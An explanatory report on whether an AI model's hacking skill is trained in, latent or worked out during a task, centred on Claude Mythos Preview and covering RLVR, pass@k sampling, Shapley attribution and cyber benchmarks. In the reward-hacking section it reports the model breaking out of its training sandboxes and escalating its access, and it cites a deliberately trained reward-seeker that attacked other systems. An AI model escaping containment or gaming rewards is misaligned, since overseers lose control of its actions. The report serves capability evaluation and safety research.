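# Where an AI model's hacking ability came from: telling trained, latent and newly worked-out capabilities apart

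## How a model could come to have a hacking skill

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write computer code. Some can now also find security flaws in software and turn them into exploits, which are working methods for gaining unauthorised access or control. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so much better at this than its predecessors that the company gave access only to selected partners. Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the model for these abilities. Its announcement of the partner programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributed them to "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", where "agentic" means that the model works through many steps with tools. Others doubted that this was the whole explanation. Beren Millidge suspected that the model had been trained directly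 on cyberattacks, in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a post he labelled highly speculative. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes?*, proposed that training had accidentally rewarded the model for breaking out of its own practice environments.

For any model that can hack, we can ask where the ability came from. A capability here means what a model can do when someone gives it a task under stated conditions, not what it tends to do unasked. Knowing how developers make a model and what happens when someone runs it helps show where a capability might enter.

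### From pretraining to a single attempt

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. For Mythos Preview, this collection combined public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Pretraining produces the base model, which has learned from a great deal of source code, and very probably from many bug reports and security write-ups, but has not yet been trained as an assistant.

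Everything after that is post-training. In fine-tuning on examples, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning it makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The variety that matters most here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an attempt succeeded. *Minerva* (2026), a paper on training models to analyse reports of cyber threats, sets out the procedure. For each task *x* with known answer *y\**, the current model produces a group of *N* attempts. A checking program gives each attempt a reward *r* between 0 and 1, and the algorithm then compares each reward with the others in its group. In the usual form of this comparison, the "advantage" of attempt *j* is

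A_j = (r_j − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why Millidge stresses a "cold start", meaning that the model needs enough prior skill, or enough worked examples, to succeed occasionally before RLVR can improve it much.

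A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In *Minerva*, an attempt is a written answer. For a hacking task, it is more often a long session in which the model runs commands, reads the output and tries again.

Developers save copies of a model during training. Anthropic, for example, describes taking "snapshots" of Mythos Preview at various points and keeping a "helpful only" version without safeguards. An evaluator can use any of these copies as a reference checkpoint, the earlier version they compare the model with to judge whether a capability is new.

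The weights stay fixed during inference, the stage when someone uses the model, but results can still vary widely with the context (the text in front of the model), the tools it can call, the token budget (how much text it may read and write before it must stop) and the scaffold (the software around the model that passes its commands to a computer, returns the results and keeps track of a long job). In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, gave models up to 100 million tokens on simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and the institute expects that a larger budget would have raised its score further. Scaffolds also matter. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 41 browser-engine flaws in which only Mythos Preview gained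 full control under the standard scaffold. One other model did so on two flaws, but only with a proprietary scaffold.

### Where each origin enters

A capability is *trained in* if a training stage produced it. It is *latent* if a specified earlier version of the model already had it but did not show it in ordinary use. It is *discovered at inference* if the model worked it out during the task, using reasoning, tools and feedback, with no change to its weights.

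A model can have a latent skill that a test fails to reveal. Anthropic had several models try to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, then repeated the test without the two flaws that had proved most useful to Mythos Preview. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better on the second version, which should have been harder. From a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that Sonnet had been picking out the two promising flaws and failing to exploit them, and that it explored the rest more deeply once they were gone. The model's weights were the same in both runs, so anyone who had seen only the first would have underrated it. Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it has, whether by prompting, better tools, repeated sampling or light fine-tuning.

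Cheng and colleagues describe a possible case of discovery at inference. In the browser-engine test, Mythos Preview wrote a highly reliable exploit for a flaw whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the test's creators, recalled privately discussing the same plan with another expert and dropping it as too complex. He knew of no public information on the technique. The model therefore probably did not recall this solution, but it may have relied on habits learned in training to devise it, such as how to debug or when to abandon an approach.

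The line between trained and latent skills is also blurred, because RLVR can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes occasionally. Millidge describes RLVR as "eliciting" spare capacity in the model, though he also credits it with the dramatic improvement. If the base model succeeded once in ten thousand tries and the finished model succeeds half the time, one evaluator may say that training brought out a latent skill and another that training created a dependable one. Both are describing the same change, so to establish whether they disagree, they need to state which checkpoint they are comparing against and how many tries they allow.

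### Deliberate training, by-products and accidents

Even a skill that plainly came from training could have got there in three ways.

A model may have a hacking skill because its developer deliberately trained it for that skill. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes such training. The model receives a software project and a description of a known flaw, and has to construct an input that triggers the flaw. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a service that automatically tests open-source software and has a collection of tens of thousands of manually confirmed flaws, a volume that the report calls unmatched by other security tasks. Large programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a crash alone is weak evidence that the model triggered the right flaw. The developers considered using a language model as judge, but found that it gave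 different verdicts on the same input. They instead based the reward on whether the type of flaw and the place in the code where the crash occurred matched the original error report.

Millidge had argued in April that hacking is almost a perfect RLVR task, for much the same reasons: practice software is free and practically unlimited, checking an attack is far easier than inventing one, and AI companies had already built the environments for training models on ordinary programming. The MiMo report supports his view that such training is feasible, but it isn't evidence about what Anthropic did.

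The skill may also be a by-product of training on programming. Finding a flaw means reading unfamiliar code closely and working out what it does with an input its author did not expect. Exploiting the flaw means testing guesses and recovering from failures over a long session. Training on programming rewards all of that, which is the gist of Anthropic's explanation. One commenter on the LessWrong post went further, arguing that attacking software takes roughly the same skills as general programming, so a good programming agent's ability to hack would need no special explanation. This is plausible for much of the work, but I don't think it covers everything, since getting past modern defences takes specialised techniques that ordinary programming seldom involves.

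A model can also learn to hack because training accidentally rewards it. Reward hacking means earning a task's reward by a route its designers did not intend. For example, a model working on a data problem in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut it off from the internet, might find a way out and download something that shortcuts the work. If the grading program checks only the final answer, the attempt scores as a success, and training strengthens the break-out along with everything else the model did in that episode. Anthropic found successful bypasses of network restrictions in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, and its monitoring tool flagged the model for escalating its access inside the environment in about 0.2%. The LessWrong post estimates from public data that training involved on the order of 100 million episodes. At that scale, even these small rates would give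 the model a lot of practice, with roughly 10,000 break-outs and 100,000 or more escalations.

The post's author is about 70% confident that these episodes made the model noticeably better at hacking. Commenters objected that it is unclear whether Anthropic kept the weight updates from the episodes it caught, that the model had little to learn after the first few episodes if it used the same trick each time, and that rewarding break-outs may make a model more eager to hack without making it more able. The last objection seems to me the most serious, because the dispute is about capability. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers deliberately trained a large model on many environments that were open to reward hacking. The behaviour spread beyond the training tasks, and the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems in simulated cyber evaluations. To show a gain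 in skill, the researchers would need to compare it with a twin model trained in sealed environments, with both models told to carry out the same attacks.

### Intent and cause

"We did not explicitly train for this" is a statement about intent, but it is easily read as a claim about what the training contained. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, made that stronger claim when it reported that Anthropic "didn’t train Claude Mythos Preview on security-related tasks". A developer could include security exercises in its standard training mix for years without aiming for a jump in hacking ability, then see one when it applied the same mix to a larger model. In that case, the original statement would be true, but the news item's claim would be false.

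Neither statement establishes the cause. Accidental reward could explain part of the skill even though the developer didn't intend it. A company might also train deliberately on security tasks and see a large gain that would have come anyway from a better base model. Finding the cause requires knowing how the model would have performed without a given part of the training, and a developer's stated aims don't show this.

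### What the tests measure

"Hacking" covers several skills, and they need not share an origin. Evaluators mostly use four kinds of test.

In capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), the model attacks a small system built for the task and proves it succeeded by recovering a hidden string. A pass shows that the model can find and exploit a particular kind of weakness in isolation. The easier sets no longer separate the best models. Mythos Preview was tested on 35 challenges from Cybench, a public collection, and solved every one in all ten trials. On the AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

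In other tests, the model must reproduce known flaws. CyberGym has 1,507 such flaws from real open-source projects. The model gets a description of each flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the attempt counts only if the repaired version does not crash on the same input. Anthropic reports 83% for Mythos Preview on single tries and 67% for its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A pass shows that the model can reach a flaw it has been told about, but not that it could have found the flaw unaided or that an attacker could do any harm with it. The MiMo developers used nearly the same exercise for training, so if a model trained that way scores high, the training is the obvious first explanation.

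Exploit development is the step after reproducing a flaw. *ExploitGym* (2026) supplies 898 real flaws, each with an input that triggers it, and the model must turn that input into unauthorised code execution, running its own instructions with privileges it should not have. With two hours per task and some standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15, according to Cheng and colleagues. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws permit such an attack, so 157 is a little over a quarter of what was achievable. ExploitBench, the browser-engine test mentioned earlier, breaks the same process into 16 steps. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any headway in exploiting them. An explanation of how models came to reproduce flaws may therefore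 not explain how they came to exploit them.

Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test whether a model can join many steps into one operation. The AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a mock company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The range has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty, so the institute concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. The version tested also matters. The institute at first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower". Epoch AI records 3 completions in 10 attempts for the version that partners received in April, and notes that some published tests had used an earlier checkpoint.

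### What turns on the answer

The most immediate use of knowing where a hacking skill came from is forecasting. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If hacking is a by-product of coding ability, the next model's hacking score should follow its coding score fairly closely. If the skill came from deliberate training, the score can jump whenever a company decides to build training environments for hacking, with little sign beforehand in general benchmarks. If much of the skill came from training that accidentally rewarded hacking, better-sealed sandboxes might slow the next model's progress.

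Where the skill came from also affects who else can reproduce it. Millidge thinks the scarce ingredients were Anthropic's practice environments and worked examples rather than the size of the model, and expected that developers could bring existing open models to a similar level within a year. If he is wrong and the skill needs a very large base model, fewer organisations can reproduce it. Anthropic has its own account of the skill's origin, but Cheng and colleagues at the company also expect models of this level to be widely available soon, within 6 to 12 months.

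Finally, where the skill came from affects whether it makes more sense to change the training or restrict the model's use. Removing security exercises makes sense if they produced the skill. If general programming practice produced it, a developer could remove it only by giving up much of what customers pay for, and would have to control access and monitor requests instead. Anthropic has tried both approaches. It limited Mythos Preview to vetted partners, and it later said, in a passage quoted under the LessWrong post, that it had "intentionally avoided" training Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Both approaches are less useful if the skill is already latent in released models, because people who have the older weights need only learn how to bring it out.

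## What it means to say where a capability came from

A capability came from a source if, without that source, the model would lack the capability or need much more help to show it. The source might be a set of security exercises, a whole stage of training or, for a solution worked out during a task, the error messages the model read. Help means anything an evaluator adds to get a success, such as hints, better tools, extra attempts or further training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is therefore a source of a skill when it makes a rare success dependable, because without it the model would need many more attempts.

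An evaluator who compares a model with one trained without security exercises has to state what, if anything, replaced those exercises. A developer who removes them could train for less time or fill the gap with ordinary programming tasks. The model with the extra programming practice would probably lose less of its hacking ability, so the security exercises would look less important.

The definition can also miss a source that has a substitute. Suppose that security exercises and ordinary programming would each have taught a model to interpret crash reports. Removing only one leaves the skill intact, so tests that remove one source at a time would not identify either as a source. The model would lose the skill only if both were removed.

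### Latent in which version?

Calling a capability "latent" means something only once the evaluator has named a reference checkpoint to compare the model with. Every skill is trained in relative to the untrained network, which has random weights and can do nothing useful, while almost every skill is already present in a copy saved an hour before release, so the reference has to fall between these extremes. A skill that is latent in the base model was still learned, through pretraining on code and security write-ups.

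The right checkpoint depends on the decision. A developer considering whether to drop security exercises from post-training should compare the finished model with the copy saved just before those exercises began. Someone worried about base models that anyone can download should ask what is latent in those weights. For a developer deciding which documents to filter out of the next pretraining run, there may be no suitable checkpoint. Developers mix documents of many kinds throughout pretraining, so every checkpoint has learned from some of the documents in question, and only a separate training run without them would give a clean comparison.

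Both versions also need the same tools, budget and number of attempts. Otherwise an older model may fail because of how it was tested rather than because of its weights, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Firefox flaws.

### Dividing the credit

It is tempting to ask what percentage of a skill came from each source. Suppose a developer trains four versions of one model and measures how often each succeeds at a hacking task, with these invented results:

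| | No cyber training | Cyber training |
|---|---|---|
| **No coding training** | 5% | 20% |
| **Coding training** | 40% | 75% |

Removing cyber training from the full model lowers success by 35 points, and removing coding training lowers it by 55. These losses sum to 90 points, although all the training together raised success by only 70. Adding up what each kind of training contributes by itself gives too low a total, with 35 points for coding and 15 for cyber, or 50 altogether. The totals differ because the two kinds of training together add 20 points more than the sum of their separate gains. Removing either kind loses those 20 points, so adding up the losses counts them twice.

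The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, is a standard way of dividing a joint gain. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes its use for training data: it takes the effect of leaving an item out and averages that effect over all possible subsets of the data. With only two sources, the calculation is short:

coding = ½ × [(40 − 5) + (75 − 20)] = ½ × (35 + 55) = 45 points

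cyber = ½ × [(20 − 5) + (75 − 40)] = ½ × (15 + 35) = 25 points

These shares sum to 70 rather than 75 because the Shapley value divides only the change from a baseline, which need not be zero. *Shapley Sets* (2023) explains this for the related problem of crediting a prediction to a model's inputs. The remaining 5 points come from whatever the model had learned before either kind of training.

The averaging rests on assumptions that we can't confirm from the four results. It gives each source 10 points of the 20-point bonus. It also gives equal weight to both orders of training, although a developer would normally teach coding first. In that order, coding adds 35 points and cyber then adds 35 more, which would suggest equal credit.

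The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used. In odds (successes divided by failures), coding training alone multiplies the model's odds of success by about 12.7 and cyber training alone by 4.75. Without any interaction, the two together would multiply the odds by about 60. The actual figure is 57, so an interaction that looks large in percentage points almost disappears when measured in odds. For many decisions, the plain removal figure is more useful than a share. A developer thinking of dropping the cyber exercises needs to know that success would fall by 35 points, which the Shapley share of 25 points would understate.

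Each added source doubles the number of versions to train. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a complete calculation on a small arithmetic task. The training problems had two, three, four or five operators, and the experimenters split each type randomly in half to make eight groups of data. They trained on all 256 combinations of groups, three times each with different random seeds, and computed the shares every two passes through the data. For five-operator problems, examples with three and four operators contributed early and then levelled off or declined, while five-operator examples became dominant later. Some interactions between pairs of groups changed sign. The shares therefore depended on when in training the experimenters measured them, and there is little reason to expect a hacking skill to be simpler.

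Nobody could afford to train 256 versions of a frontier model. According to *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), the ordinary method has been limited to very small models and can't target the model that a particular training run produced. The paper's alternative estimates the training data's contributions during a single run from the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights. This needs access to the model throughout training, which outsiders rarely have. Experiments that delete data and retrain the model are more direct, but they face the same cost problem.

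### What counts as having a capability

So far this report has used success rates to measure capability, but a model may have an ability and fail to show it, or succeed without having the ability. Philosophers face the same problem with people. A traditional answer, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, is the conditional analysis: a person is able to do something if she would do it were she to try.

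A version of this analysis works for language models. A model can do a task if, under some set of conditions (including the prompt, scaffold and sampling method), it reliably succeeds whenever its output is a genuine attempt at that task. An output counts as an attempt if aiming at the task explains it better than any alternative does, whether or not the model has intentions or a mind. An evaluator can check this by changing the input. If a model is analysing a program for a flaw, repairing the flaw should change its answer, but renaming the variables should not. A model that recites a memorised exploit is likely to give the same answer for the repaired program. In that case, it succeeded on the original only because the test happened to match the exploit, which is poor evidence that it can find flaws.

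The analysis also distinguishes refusal from inability. Safety training may make a model decline nearly every request to attack software without reducing its success rate on the few attempts it still makes. In that case, the model is as capable as before but shows it less often. Elicitation can also affect either whether a model attempts a task or whether it succeeds. A few examples in the prompt may get a model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step may make a given attempt more likely to succeed.

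The test "it would succeed if it tried" is harder to apply to a model that succeeds once in a thousand runs. If the model refused or drifted to another task in 998 of those runs, it succeeded in one of two genuine attempts, and the evaluator should find a way to elicit more. If all thousand runs were genuine attempts, the model almost always failed when it tried, so on the ordinary reading it lacks the ability.

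A success rate of one in a thousand may be enough for an attacker. With 5,000 independent attempts and a program that recognises success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. If repeated sampling counts as one of the conditions under which the model reliably succeeds, then the same weights do have the ability. But with no limit on sampling, a program that produced random characters would have every ability too, since it would eventually output a working exploit. Repeated attempts also gain nothing if a model always succeeds on one flaw in a thousand and never on the others, even though its average success rate is the same.

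The conditional analysis is good at excluding refusals and memorised answers, but it doesn't settle how much success is enough. For questions about origin, it is better to report a success rate with a stated budget than a yes or no. Even one success in a thousand attempts can matter to training. At that rate, in RLVR with groups of eight attempts, about 0.8% of groups would contain a success to strengthen, so learning would be slow but possible.

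### Measuring help in bits

Another way to measure the help a model needs is to ask how much it must learn from examples before it can do the task. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that could distinguish eliciting a skill from teaching one. Two models can score equally badly before fine-tuning, when one has the skill latent and the other lacks it altogether. Excess description length (EDL) tracks what happens as they learn:

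EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n · L_test(θ\*)

The sum runs over *n* training examples, each with a question *x_i* and a correct answer *y_i*. Here θ_{i−1} is the model just before it trains on example *i*, and the loss ℓ is −log₂ of the probability that this model gave to the correct answer. The loss is 2 bits if that probability is one in four, and zero if it is 1. L_test(θ\*) is the average loss of the finished model on new questions of the same kind.

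The sum is the total surprise of the answers when the model first saw them. It is also the length of the message needed to send all the answers to someone who has an identical copy of the model and trains it as they arrive. Subtracting the surprise that would remain after training gives the EDL, the useful information the model absorbed. If the answers are random, no amount of training makes new ones less surprising, so the expected EDL is zero.

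An example built on two of the paper's simplified cases shows the expected difference. Suppose two models guess at four-choice questions, so each answer initially costs them 2 bits. One has the skill latent, and a single example is enough to show it which skill to apply. The other must learn 100 separate facts and can answer a question only after seeing an example of the relevant fact. Donoway and colleagues derive a formula for this second kind of learning, with *K* facts that each save Δ bits:

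EDL / n = (KΔ / n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

With *K* = 100 and Δ = 2, the absorbed information per example is:

| Training examples | Eliciting the latent skill | Teaching 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 179 | 0.01 bits | 0.60 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.002 bits | 0.20 bits |

When training elicits a skill, EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows, because later examples add almost nothing. If training teaches the skill instead, EDL per example can rise at first, because each example becomes more useful as the model learns the other pieces. It falls once the model has seen nearly everything. Total EDL also differs, at 2 bits for the latent skill and about 200 bits for the facts. An evaluator needs to test small datasets as well as large ones, because both curves fall when the datasets are large.

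Even a model that must learn a skill from scratch may quickly learn the answer format, which produces an early fall that resembles elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

Changing the reference checkpoint (θ_0 in the formula, the model at the start) can change the verdict. In experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarise, a model that had first been taught multiplication no longer had to learn a later task. Training only elicited it, using roughly 10 to 100 times less information. The empirical paper *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation generally needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half the gain from full fine-tuning.

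The theory's assumptions fit hacking poorly. Training and test examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and the proof that expected EDL can't be negative assumes that no training step makes the model worse on average. The measured EDL also depends on the training method, so comparisons between models should use the same method. The analysis covers only fine-tuning on examples with known answers, whereas the training most likely to produce an exploit-writing model is reinforcement learning. An evaluator could instead fine-tune an earlier checkpoint on written exploits, but many different exploits can work against one flaw, so a model might assign a very low probability to the text of a particular exploit and still be able to write another that works.

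### What each origin predicts

The definitions predict different test results. Researchers can check a prediction about fine-tuning on models whose training history they control. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the skill was latent when they tested ways of bringing it out. Most of the other predictions below are inferences from the definitions. The predictions describe pure cases, and a real skill may fit more than one column. The reference checkpoint is a copy of the model saved just before the training stage suspected of producing the skill.

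| Test | Trained in after the checkpoint | Latent in the checkpoint | Discovered at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling the checkpoint many times | Success stays near zero within any practical number of attempts | Occasional successes appear and add up over many attempts | Success depends on giving the checkpoint the same tools, feedback and token budget |
| Fine-tuning the checkpoint | The skill needs many varied examples | A few examples bring a large gain | Examples of general methods, such as debugging, help more than examples of unrelated exploits |
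| Deleting training data | Removing the responsible later data removes the skill: security exercises if the training was deliberate, programming tasks if the skill was a by-product, rewarded break-outs if it was accidental | Removing later data makes the skill rarer but easy to recover; removing the relevant pretraining data weakens it at the root | Removing any one exploit from the data matters little; removing practice at long tasks may matter a lot |
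| Comparing the network's internals | The finished model has mechanisms that the checkpoint lacks | Both versions have the mechanisms, but the finished model uses them more readily | The weights stay fixed during the task, and the solution takes shape in the model's written reasoning and tool results |
| Changing conditions during the task | The model succeeds quickly, even with little feedback | The right prompt or scaffold makes the checkpoint succeed too | Success drops sharply when the evaluator removes feedback or shortens the session |
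| Comparing released models | Scores jump when the relevant training changes | An older model catches up when evaluators retest it with better elicitation | The same model scores higher with a larger token budget |

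## Sampling an earlier version of the model many times

The simplest way to check whether a skill was latent is to give the reference checkpoint the same problem many times. If it sometimes succeeds, later training may only have made success more frequent. Training may have added something if the checkpoint never succeeds, though repeated failure is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Counting successes and failures

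Evaluators report the result as pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* at 0.1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 1,000 attempts produce at least one success 63% of the time.

In practice *p* is unknown. An evaluator could make exactly *k* attempts and see whether any succeeded, but one such run gives a noisy answer. It is better to make a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the successes, *c*, and compute

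pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 200 attempts, the estimate of pass@100 is 1 − (100 × 99)/(200 × 199), or about 75%. Putting the observed rate of 1% into the first formula gives 63%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The second formula is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. But when *k* equals *n*, the estimate for each problem is again either 0 or 1, so the far end of a pass@k curve is the noisiest part.

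If all *n* attempts fail, the model's success rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the success rate *p* at which *n* failures in a row would have a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 128 failures the bound is 2.3%, and a model with that success rate would have a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 200 attempts. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) made up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem, which lowers the bound to 0.037% if all 8,192 fail.

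### The case that training only sharpens

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes its existing ones more reliable. Much of the evidence for the second view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The maximum *k* ranged from 128 to 1,024. The pre-RLVR models used for mathematics were base models (Llama 3.1 8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights), while those used for the other subjects had already had some post-training.

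On a single attempt, the RLVR models were ahead. As *k* grew into the tens or hundreds, the earlier versions caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-weight model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
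|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's chance of success on the first try, but the number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell by about 43.

Mathematics graders usually check only the final answer, so some of the base model's rare successes might have been lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning.

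Some simple theory shows how much training can achieve without adding any solutions. Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised form of RLVR that treats each problem separately. If the base model gives correct answers a total probability *c*, training changes it to

c′ = e^β · c / (1 − c + e^β · c)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. With *c* at 0.1% and e^β at 1,000, the success rate rises to 50%, and each correct solution keeps the same share of the successes as before. In this idealised case pass@k can never fall. Real training has to use one set of weights for every problem, so improving at one kind can make the model worse at another. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, saw this happen in Llama and Gemma models, which lost some skills they had already mastered while gaining others.

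### The case that training adds something

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. ProRL, Nvidia's method for prolonged reinforcement learning, was an early sign that it might. Its developers reported that it expanded what a model could do on puzzles where the starting model did poorly. ProRL includes several measures to keep the model exploring. For example, training penalises the model for straying from a reference model, and ProRL periodically resets that reference.

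Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested the resulting models with far more attempts. The starting model was a small one that had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, so it wasn't strictly a base model. Across all the benchmarks, the starting model and the second version of ProRL both solved 2,388 questions. ProRL alone solved another 48, and the starting model alone solved another 175. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may miss it in a repeat. But if the two models had equal success rates, chance would produce about as many gains as losses.

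The results also varied by task. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier ProRL version answered 96% correctly in one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% in one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL reached only 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown. ProRL therefore expanded what the model could solve on some tasks, though overall it lost more than it gained.

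The strongest evidence of new ability comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They created a programming language based on a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Because the language was new, no model could have seen it in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes that contain a particular colour pattern. The reference checkpoint, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

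Ordinary RLVR also failed, because every attempt earned zero. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed. Partial credit alone soon stalled, with hardly any complete solutions. It had nevertheless changed the model enough for some attempts to succeed once the researchers switched back to a pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more steps the success rate stayed below 1%, then it climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. ("Grokking" is the usual term for such a sudden jump after a long plateau.)

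For any single puzzle, 128 failures put an upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate. Together, the 12,800 failures put the average success rate below about 0.023%, or one in 4,300. The pass-or-fail version of training also made no progress, even though training drew 768 attempts at every step at its default settings. A somewhat larger sample would probably not have revealed the skill, so it makes sense to describe the skill as trained in, relative to this checkpoint.

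The recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit never led to a complete solution. In other tests, on programs that simulate bouncing balls, the trained model combined skills it had practised separately to solve 60–70% of problems of a kind it had almost never solved before, but it solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

### What decides the result

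A later reply by Wang and colleagues suggests that the two sides partly disagree about how many attempts should count. They trained models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a model had never solved in 128 attempts, 22.6% became reliably solvable, with an average success rate of 60%. This can happen because the steps' success rates multiply. If each of five steps succeeds 30% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.24% of the time, but at 70% per step it succeeds about 17% of the time.

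Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they treat a problem as beyond the model if the model never solves it in extensive sampling. Yet a model with a 0.24% success rate has a 91% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts. The same skill may therefore look new when the limit is 128 attempts but would usually look latent when it is 1,000.

Training on another model's solutions can also expand the set of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 attempts per problem to find problems a model rarely or never solved. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of these problems, then returned to reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it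 by 0.5. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning scored well above its base model at every *k*. The teacher probably supplied the new methods, and RLVR may then have helped the model use them reliably.

These results are less contradictory than they look. RLVR mainly makes existing abilities more reliable when the checkpoint already succeeds occasionally, the reward is pass-or-fail and the problems resemble ones the model has seen before. In one such case, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that, given 64 attempts at each problem, a base model could solve all 29 of the problems that training had apparently taught it to solve. Training is more likely to extend what the model can do when the starting success rate is close to zero and something else guides learning, such as partial credit, practice on the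 component steps or a teacher's solutions.

Developers who train models to hack can supply all of these. Hacking also differs from the tasks in the sceptical studies, where the model mostly writes out one answer and a program grades it. Yue and colleagues suggest that RLVR may fail to find new methods partly because the model can't act, see what happens and try again. A model can do this while hacking. The mathematics results are therefore weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new hacking skills.

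### Applying the test to hacking

If an attack has ten independent steps and the checkpoint completes each step half the time, it completes the whole attack about once in 1,000 tries (0.5^10 = 1/1,024). In 128 attempts, it would have an 88% chance of never succeeding, so it would probably look incapable even though it could do each step.

If training raised each step's success rate to 90%, the whole attack would succeed 35% of the time. Training could achieve nearly as much by teaching the model to notice a failure and try again, without making any single attempt more likely to succeed. With three tries per step, each step succeeds 87.5% of the time and the whole attack 26%. A large jump in the finished model's success rate may therefore come from persistence rather than new knowledge of security.

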